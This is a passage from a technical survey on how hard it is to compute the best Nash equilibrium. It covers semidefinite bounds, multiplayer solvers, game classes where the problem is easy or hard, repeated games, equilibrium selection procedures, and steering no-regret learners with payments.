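Ahmadi and Zhang tested the bound on 100 games of size 5×5 and 100 of size 10×10, with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared it with the true optimum, which they found by listing all extreme equilibria. The bound was exact in "a large number" of the games.

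These conditions don't exclude any correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a mediator draws a row and a column. We can form a matrix with an entry for each pair of strategies, including pairs that belong to the same player. Each entry is the probability that the mediator recommends both strategies. Two different rows are never drawn together, so their entry is 0. The matrix is positive semidefinite and satisfies all the other conditions. The bound is therefore the total in the best correlated equilibrium, which a linear program can also compute.

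The bound works in the game with cooperation and defection, where it is exactly 0.2. In chicken, it is 10.5, but the best Nash equilibrium totals only about 9.33. In Conitzer and Sandholm's satisfiability game with at least three variables per clause, the bound is 2n − 2 whether or not the formula is satisfiable, so it doesn't help determine satisfiability, which is what makes the game hard.

### More than two players

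With three players, the program contains products of probabilities and is no longer linear. A standard solver replaces each product pq with a variable that must lie between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). These limits are loose. If two players each have two actions and play each with probability 1/2, all four variables can equal 1/2, although they should add up to 1.

In *Computing Optimal Nash Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2023), Zhang, An and Subrahmanian require the products to form a probability distribution that agrees with each player's own probabilities. They also reuse products of several probabilities across players' payoffs, which reduces the number of products from 2,044 to 564 for seven players with two actions each. The table shows average running times on random games, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per game.

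| Players | Actions each | New method | Standard program | Listing all equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 11 s |
| 7 | 2 | 25 s | 429 s, 20% unsolved | 97% unsolved |
| 3 | 5 | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | all unsolved |
| 3 | 13 | 38 s | 342 s, 27% unsolved | all unsolved |

The new method left 10% of three-player games with 17 actions per player unsolved. It took at most about 2 seconds on six-player games from three GAMUT classes.

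Other games are much harder for the same solver. In *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025) tested it on 96 GAMUT games with five or six players and three to six actions each, and it failed to solve 76 of them within an hour. Their own solver found an equilibrium in all 96, but not necessarily the best one. For each action, it multiplies the action's probability by what a player loses by choosing it instead of a best reply, and then minimises the largest of these products. That minimum is zero at every equilibrium, so it does not distinguish better equilibria from worse ones. A solver for the best equilibrium has to optimise the total instead and enforce the equilibrium conditions separately.

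Černý and colleagues also found that many benchmark games are too easy. In games from five GAMUT classes, they searched for the pure strategy profile (one in which no player randomises) from which players could gain least by deviating. The search finished within two seconds on every game. Only one class consistently produced games with non-trivial equilibria, and they used it for their 96 test games. Fast results on the other classes are therefore weak evidence that a solver can solve hard games.

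For trees with hidden information, the newest solvers also look for a single equilibrium. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) extends the sequence form to three players, and *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* (2026) follows a path to an equilibrium. Zhang, An and Subrahmanian's method can find the best equilibrium of a tree, but it must first convert the tree to a matrix, which may be exponentially larger. For deterministic two-player trees with perfect information, the algorithm of Littman and colleagues finds the best subgame-perfect equilibrium in polynomial time.

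### Classes where the hardness disappears

Zero-sum matrix games and matrix games with common payoffs are easy for reasons explained earlier. Several broader classes are easy because their games have a best equilibrium that uses only a few strategies.

**Few strategies for one player.** If Player 1 has k rows, some best equilibrium uses at most k columns. Once Player 1's strategy in a best equilibrium is fixed, Player 2's probabilities have to satisfy one linear condition per row and add up to 1. The total payoff is highest at a corner of the region these conditions define, where at most k columns have positive probability. With two rows and 1,000 columns, an algorithm has to try three sets of rows with 500,500 sets of columns. It can feasibly solve the resulting 1.5 million or so small linear programs. For any fixed k, the number of programs grows polynomially with the number of columns.

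**Low-rank payoffs.** A matrix has rank at most k if it is the sum of k matrices whose entries are each a number for the row times a number for the column. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that if A and B both have rank at most k, any equilibrium can be turned into one with the same payoffs in which each player uses at most k + 1 strategies. By Carathéodory's theorem, Player 2 can switch to at most k + 1 of the columns already in use without changing the payoff of any of Player 1's rows, and Player 1 can do the same with rows. An algorithm can therefore find the best equilibrium by trying all such small sets of strategies, which takes polynomial time for a fixed k.

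A game can be hard to solve even when the sum of its payoff matrices, A + B, has low rank. Zero-sum games have rank 0. For rank 1, Bharat Adsul and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm that finds one equilibrium, but Ruta Mehta proved that finding even one is PPAD-hard from rank 3 onwards.

**Random games.** Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved in 2007 that if all payoffs are independent random numbers from a uniform or normal distribution, a large game very likely has an equilibrium in which each player uses just two strategies. The probability that it has none shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the number of strategies per player. An algorithm that tries small sets of strategies first therefore usually finds an equilibrium quickly.

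This doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is the best one, but it is often close when payoffs are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Large games of this kind have about a 63% chance of having at least one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. If each player has n strategies, each player's payoff in such an equilibrium is the highest of n random numbers, which averages n/(n + 1). With 100 strategies per player, the expected total is about 1.98, and no equilibrium can exceed 2. Ahmadi and Zhang used random games of this kind, so their results may not carry over to games with more structure.

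### Classes where the hardness persists

**Payoffs of 0 and 1.** Restricting the payoffs to two values doesn't help. Bruno Codenotti and Daniel Štefankovič showed in 2005 that several questions about the equilibria of such games are as hard as in general. Large numbers aren't necessary because a network can encode a hard problem in its pattern of connections, as in McLennan and Tourky's reduction from the clique problem, which uses only these two payoffs. Even finding one equilibrium is PPAD-complete for these games.

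**Planar games with uniform strategies.** A strategy is uniform if it plays each of the actions it uses with equal probability. A game's network has a point for each row and each column. An arrow runs from a row to a column if Player 1 gets a positive payoff when that row and column are played, and from the column to the row if Player 2 does. The game is planar if this network can be drawn without crossing arrows.

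In matching pennies, for example, Player 1 wins if two coins show the same side, and Player 2 wins otherwise. With payoffs of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the arrows form a cycle through all four strategies. Each strategy wins against exactly one of the opponent's, so it is an equilibrium for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

According to Ishizuka and Kamiyama (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Computing Uniform Nash Equilibria on Planar Bimatrix Games*, every planar game with payoffs of 0 and 1 has a uniform equilibrium, and an earlier algorithm finds one in polynomial time. Without planarity, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. They prove that it is also NP-complete for planar games if one player has two different non-zero payoffs instead of one. In a uniform equilibrium, all the strategies a player uses must have the same total payoff against the strategies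 the opponent uses. With two different non-zero payoffs, one large payoff can balance many small ones. The proof uses this to build games that have a uniform equilibrium only if a formula is satisfiable.

These results are about whether a uniform equilibrium exists. They don't show how hard it is to find the best equilibrium of a planar game.

**Two-action network games.** In a network game, each player plays a two-player game with every neighbour, must choose the same action in all of them, and gets the sum of the payoffs. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games*, study network games in which each player has two actions and cannot randomise. If all the two-player games are pure-coordination games, any two neighbours are in equilibrium when they choose the same action, so the whole network is in equilibrium when everyone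 chooses action 1 or everyone chooses action 2.

The highest total payoff in these games can be found in polynomial time if the players don't have to be in equilibrium. This is a minimum cut problem, which means dividing the network into two groups while losing as little as possible on the connections between them. But finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard, even in simple coordination games where neither of the two obvious equilibria is clearly the best.

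This is because the highest total may require a player to act against their own interests. Suppose connections to other players commit one of Ann's neighbours to action 1 and another to action 2. If Ann chooses action 1, she gets 1 and the first neighbour gets 10. If she chooses action 2, she and the second neighbour get 2 each. Action 1 gives a total of 11 instead of 4, but in equilibrium Ann chooses action 2. The minimum cut method maximizes only the total, so it can't ensure that every player's action is the best one for that player.

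If neighbours prefer to choose different actions, finding the highest total is NP-hard even without the equilibrium conditions, because the task then includes the maximum cut problem. That problem asks for the division of a network into two groups that separates as many connected pairs as possible.

### Repeated games

Repeating a matrix game can make a good equilibrium easier to find. Suppose two players repeat the game forever and care about their average payoffs. They can agree on a sequence of cells and threaten to punish anyone who deviates. Let m₁ be the lowest average payoff to which Player 2 can hold Player 1, and let m₂ be the same quantity with the roles swapped. Each is the value of a zero-sum game, so a linear program can compute it.

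An average payoff below m₁ can't be part of an equilibrium, because Player 1 could guarantee more. But any average of cells that gives the players at least m₁ and m₂ can be, because the threats make deviating unprofitable. The best equilibrium is therefore the solution of a small linear program, where pᵢⱼ is the share of rounds in which the players choose row i and column j:

maximise the sum of pᵢⱼ(aᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ) over all cells, subject to

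- the sum of pᵢⱼaᵢⱼ is at least m₁;
- the sum of pᵢⱼbᵢⱼ is at least m₂;
- all pᵢⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1.

Some optimal solution uses at most three cells, and the players can go through them in a fixed cycle. In 2003, Michael Littman and Peter Stone used threats of this kind in a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player repeated games. Their algorithm maximises the product of the players' gains over m₁ and m₂ instead of the sum of their payoffs.

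In chicken, each driver can hold the other to 2 by always daring. Both drivers can therefore yield in every round, for a total of 12 per round, compared with 10.5 for the best correlated equilibrium of a single round. A driver who dares once gets 7 instead of 6, but if the other driver dares in the next round, the first gets at most 2 instead of 6, which more than cancels the gain. In the game with cooperation and defection, m₁ and m₂ are both 0.1, so the players can cooperate forever and get a total of 1.8 per round instead of 0.2. They must not know when the game will end. If they know which round is the last, they defect in that round whatever happened earlier, so defection in the second-to-last round can't be punished and they defect there too, and so on back to the first.

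The method doesn't extend to three or more players. Christian Borgs and colleagues proved in 2008 that finding even one equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is PPAD-hard. Two players who want to punish a third have to randomise independently, so their joint strategy involves products of probabilities. Computing the most severe punishment is NP-hard.

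## What follows from the gap between any equilibrium and the best one

Whether these hardness results matter outside complexity theory depends on what people use equilibria for. As Gilboa and Zemel argue, the difficulty of computing an equilibrium matters when someone has to negotiate or propose it, but perhaps not when it only describes a steady state.

### Steady states have to come from somewhere

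That exemption is sound for a system already in equilibrium, but it gives less reason to expect that a system will reach one. As Conitzer and Sandholm point out, players who converge to an equilibrium by following simple learning rules are together running an algorithm that finds it. Roughgarden argues that if a computer could simulate each player's decisions in polynomial time, and the group always reached an equilibrium after a polynomial number of interactions, the computer could find the equilibrium in polynomial time by simulating the whole group. A process that quickly reached some equilibrium in every bimatrix game would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PPAD, and one that always reached the best equilibrium as quickly would imply that P = NP.

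People might be able to compute things that no fast algorithm can. Conitzer and Sandholm accept that this is possible in principle, but Roughgarden knows of no evidence for it.

Some natural processes can fail to reach an equilibrium, or take very many steps to reach one. In fictitious play, each player chooses a best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium. In congestion games, players choose resources such as roads, whose costs depend on how many players use them. Players who take turns switching to a lower-cost option always end at a pure equilibrium, but the number of switches can be exponential in the number of players. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) shows that in congestion games, even finding a profile in which nobody chooses their worst reply is as hard as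 finding a pure equilibrium.

Another obstacle would remain even if P = NP. Players who initially know only their own payoffs have to learn about each other's through their moves. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) explains a proof by Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein that such players must exchange far more information to reach an approximate equilibrium in general bimatrix games than in zero-sum games. So no learning rule of this kind can converge quickly in all bimatrix games, however much computing power the players have.

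### Hardness and prediction

Roughgarden's earlier survey treats hardness as a reason to doubt that equilibria predict behaviour, but its answer to whether we should therefore discard the Nash equilibrium is "Of course not". The Barbados lectures add that the concept already had a problem unrelated to computation. If two friends want to meet at a street corner in Manhattan, every intersection is an equilibrium. Finding one is easy, but predicting that the friends will play an equilibrium gives almost no information about where they will go. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, similarly asks why players should arrive at an equilibrium in a one-off game that has several. The lectures also caution that a fast algorithm is only weak evidence that players will reach an equilibrium, because people don't usually make decisions by solving linear programs.

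The PPAD-completeness of finding an equilibrium counts against the prediction that players will always reach one. The NP-hardness of finding the best equilibrium counts against the stronger prediction that they will find the best one. It adds no evidence against the weaker prediction, since players stuck at a bad equilibrium are still at an equilibrium.

Focal-point theory sometimes makes this stronger prediction. In its account of the theory, *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) describes players as implicitly coordinating on the equilibrium that is most obvious or mutually advantageous. In Conitzer and Sandholm's satisfiability game, the obvious equilibrium is for both players to choose the fallback strategy f. The more advantageous equilibria, with far higher payoffs, exist only if the formula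 is satisfiable, and players who always found one when it existed would be solving an NP-hard problem.

Another reply starts from data, since an economist often observes what players did but has to infer their payoffs. *On the Existence of Low-Rank Explanations for Mixed Strategy Behavior* (2013) studies when a game whose equilibria are easy to compute can explain the observations. If one can, the hardness of other games is no objection to using Nash equilibrium as a model. This reply works better for the first prediction than for the second, because a plausible way of finding an equilibrium doesn't explain why players ended up at this one when a better one was available.

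### The equilibrium that a procedure selects

A theorist can deal with multiple equilibria by naming a procedure and predicting whatever it selects. According to *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011), this was the motivation for several path-following methods. The best known is the tracing procedure, which John Harsanyi proposed in 1975 and developed further with Reinhard Selten. Each player begins with a prior belief about what the other will do. At stage t, which rises from 0 to 1, a player's payoff from an action is

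(1 − t) × (payoff against the prior belief) + t × (payoff against the opponent's actual strategy).

At t = 0 only the beliefs count, so each player normally has a single best action. The procedure then follows the equilibrium as t increases to 1, when the players play the real game. In almost all games it selects exactly one equilibrium.

In the drivers' game, both players get 2 if both keep left, 1 if both keep right and 0 otherwise. Suppose Player 1 believes that Player 2 keeps left with probability 0.4, while Player 2 believes that Player 1 keeps left with probability 0.1. At first Player 1 keeps left, which has an expected payoff of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for keeping right. Player 2 keeps right, which has an expected payoff of 0.9, compared with 0.2 for keeping left. As t rises, Player 1 gives more weight to Player 2's actual choice, which is right. At t = 1/6, left and right both have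 an expected payoff of 2/3 for Player 1, who then switches to the right. Player 2 would have switched to the left only at t ≈ 0.26. The procedure therefore selects the worse of the two pure equilibria.

Goldberg and colleagues prove that finding the equilibrium this procedure selects is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. The same is true of the Lemke–Howson algorithm, whichever label it drops first. The difficulty comes from a small change to the End-of-the-Line problem. In the original problem, any endpoint other than the given start is a solution, and we can check it by looking at its neighbours. A selection procedure requires the other end of the path that begins at the given start. A proposed endpoint might belong to a different path, and there is no obvious short proof that it doesn't.

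For the tracing procedure, the proof constructs games in which following the equilibrium amounts to following such a path from its start. Lemke–Howson is harder to handle because the choice of which label to drop first might let the algorithm avoid the hard part of the game. Goldberg and colleagues therefore put two copies of the hard game inside a larger one. At least one copy doesn't contain the dropped label, and the equilibrium restricted to that copy gives the end of the path.

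This result is stronger than the exponential length of some Lemke–Howson paths, because it rules out any other method that finds the same equilibrium in polynomial time, unless P = PSPACE. It doesn't matter to someone who runs Lemke–Howson just to get an equilibrium, but it does to a theorist who predicts that players will reach the one selected by the tracing procedure, since in large games there may be no feasible way to compute that equilibrium.

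For bimatrix games, the three tasks compare as follows.

| Task | Complexity | Checking a proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find some equilibrium | PPAD-complete | m + n comparisons |
| Find the best equilibrium | NP-hard | coNP-hard |
| Find the equilibrium that Lemke–Howson or the tracing procedure reaches | PSPACE-complete | no short proof known |

A computer that could solve every NP problem instantly could find the best equilibrium but might be unable to find the equilibrium a simple procedure selects.

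### Checking advice and proving that it is the best

Suppose an adviser recommends an equilibrium to two players, who can easily check that it is one. The adviser can prove that a better equilibrium exists by producing it, but there may be no short proof that none exists. In the satisfiability game, both players choosing f is the best equilibrium if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. Deciding whether a given equilibrium is the best one is therefore coNP-hard.

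For correlated equilibria, linear programming duality always provides a short proof of optimality. Multiplying the obedience conditions by suitable numbers and adding them up gives an upper bound on the total payoff, such as the bound of 10.5 in chicken.

A designer who wants to know how much players are losing also needs to know how good the best equilibrium is. Suppose two drivers in chicken have settled on an equilibrium where one always dares and the other always yields, for a total of 9. There are at least three benchmarks:

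| Benchmark | Total | Shortfall | Computing the benchmark in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best cell of the matrix | 12 | 3 | look at every cell |
| Best correlated equilibrium | 10.5 | 1.5 | solve a linear program |
| Best Nash equilibrium | about 9.33 | about 0.33 | NP-hard |

Only the last benchmark isolates the loss from settling on the wrong equilibrium. The first includes gains that would require players to act against their own interests, and the second includes gains that require a mediator. These first two are easy to compute but can be very misleading. In the satisfiability game, both can be 2n − 2 even when the formula is unsatisfiable. Players who choose f may therefore be missing out on nearly all of this amount or on nothing, and no fast algorithm can always determine which unless P = NP.

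Theorists often avoid the problem by studying the price of anarchy, which compares equilibria with the best possible outcome. They prove a bound for a whole class of games without computing the best equilibrium of any particular game. The bound can guarantee that every equilibrium is reasonably good, but it doesn't measure how far a given pair of players is from their best equilibrium.

### What learning players reach

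A player's regret is how much more the best single action in hindsight would have earned, on average per round, than the player did. The exponential weights algorithm keeps regret low by giving every action a weight and picking actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it increases the weights of actions that would have done well relative to the others. Regret falls below ε after on the order of (log n)/ε² rounds, whatever the opponent does, and the player doesn't need to know the opponent's payoffs.

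If both players learn this way in a zero-sum game, their average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. In a general-sum game, their play over the rounds forms an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed action. This follows from the definition of regret.

Players without regret may still do badly. Two drivers who always keep right have no regret, because either one would have got 0 every time by keeping left instead. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a stag hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can hunt a hare alone. The learners end up at the worse equilibrium from three of four starting points, and reach the better one only when they start close to it.

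*Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) examines whether any learning process could quickly reach a nearly optimal coarse correlated equilibrium. The players randomise independently in each round, so T rounds produce a mixture of T pairs of independent strategies. When T = 1, the best such equilibrium is the best Nash equilibrium, which is NP-hard to find. When T = n, the number of actions each player has, a weighted mixture can reproduce any joint distribution. In round i, Player 1 plays row i and Player 2 plays each column with its conditional probability given row i. A linear program can then find the best coarse correlated equilibrium.

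The problem does not become gradually easier between these extremes. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it remains NP-hard for T = n^(1−δ), for any fixed δ > 0, if the permitted errors shrink like a certain power of 1/n.

The proof extends Gilboa and Zemel's clique game, in which players pick or guess points of a network and get a small bonus for picking the same point. If the network has a clique of 12 points, players with a single round can mix evenly over all 12 and match with probability 1/12. With three rounds, they can split the clique into three groups of four and use one group per round, which raises the probability to 1/4. Each point still comes up only 1/12 of the time overall, so a player gains nothing by committing in advance to guessing one point. In any near-optimal mixture of T rounds, at least one round has weight 1/T or more, and we can use its strategies to find a clique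 about 1/T as large as the largest. Finding a clique within a factor of n^(1−δ) of the largest is NP-hard, so the problem stays hard even when T is almost as large as n.

This barrier applies even if a central computer knows the whole game and controls both players. But it only limits how quickly learning can succeed. For automated bidders with 1,000 actions each, 1,000 rounds may not be many. The theorem also concerns very small errors. For larger errors, Anagnostides and colleagues show that the problem takes quasi-polynomial time when T is small, assuming planted cliques are hard to find.

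With many players, extra rounds no longer solve the problem. Fifty players with two actions each have more than 10¹⁵ combinations of actions, so the linear program is far too large to solve, even if the game has a short description, as network games do. Simple learning still reaches some approximate coarse correlated equilibrium quickly. But Barman and Ligett (2015) prove in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* that it is NP-hard to find one any better than the worst.

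They start from a game with n players in which it is NP-hard to decide whether some combination of actions has a total payoff of at least W. In the new game, each player can also opt out:

- If nobody opts out, the players share the original total equally.
- If exactly one player opts out, that player gets W/n and the others get nothing.
- If several opt out, each of them gets W/n² and the others get nothing.

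Everyone opting out is an equilibrium with a total of W/n, and no coarse correlated equilibrium has a lower total. In any better equilibrium, all players must sometimes stay in. When they do, a player who had committed to opting out would have got W/n, so staying in must give each player at least W/n on average. This is possible only if some combination in the original game has a total of at least W. Anyone who could tell whether a better equilibrium exists could therefore solve the original problem.

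Barman and Ligett also identify an easier class, aggregative games, in which a player's payoff depends only on their own action and a short summary of everyone's actions. For example, a firm's profit in a market may depend only on its own output and the industry's total output. For these games, they give an efficient algorithm that finds an approximate correlated equilibrium with nearly optimal total payoff.

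### Steering learners with payments

A public authority could try to move people to a better equilibrium by advertising it. According to Zhang and colleagues, Balcan and coauthors suggested this in 2009 but warned that people won't follow such advice blindly. Zhang and colleagues instead let a mediator pay the players, and assume only that the players' average regret goes to zero over time.

Suppose the target is a pure equilibrium and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The mediator pays each player who follows the target a small bonus α, plus 1 if any other player deviates. In the drivers' game, with payoffs halved to fit the scale, a driver then gets 1 + α by keeping left, whatever the other does, and at most 0.5 by keeping right. Both drivers therefore learn to keep left, after which the mediator pays only the bonuses.

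The mediator can make these bonuses smaller if the game lasts longer. If total regret after T rounds is about √T, and each departure from the target lowers a player's payoff by at least α, players can depart only about √T/α times. The average payment per round is then at most about α + 1/(α√T). This bound is lowest when α is about T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, the average payment is then around 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million.

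The total payment still grows without limit, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it must. With a fixed budget, players could leave the bad equilibrium only when payments made that worthwhile, then return for good once the money ran out, and their average regret would still approach zero.

Steering is harder in game trees if the mediator sees only the moves that players actually make. To reward a first cooperative move without also paying players after they all cooperate, the mediator sometimes has to pay at a node that play rarely reaches. The payment there has to be large, so no fixed limit on payments per round works for all trees. Steering is possible again if the limit can grow with the number of rounds T, but the guaranteed upper bound on the average payment falls only as T^(−1/8).

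The mediator may also have to give advice to steer players to a mixed equilibrium. Otherwise, learners can keep returning to pure equilibria unless the payments stay large. A mediator who gives advice can steer them to any Bayes-correlated equilibrium, a class that contains the Nash, extensive-form correlated and communication equilibria.

The mediator still has to choose a target. It can compute the best Bayes-correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, and this is at least as good as the best Nash equilibrium, which is no easier for a mediator to find than for anyone else. If the mediator sees the players' full strategies, it can learn this target while steering, with errors and average payments that shrink like T^(−1/6). These guarantees depend polynomially on the number of leaves in the tree, but a compactly described game with many players can have an exponentially large tree, so Barman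 and Ligett's result still applies.
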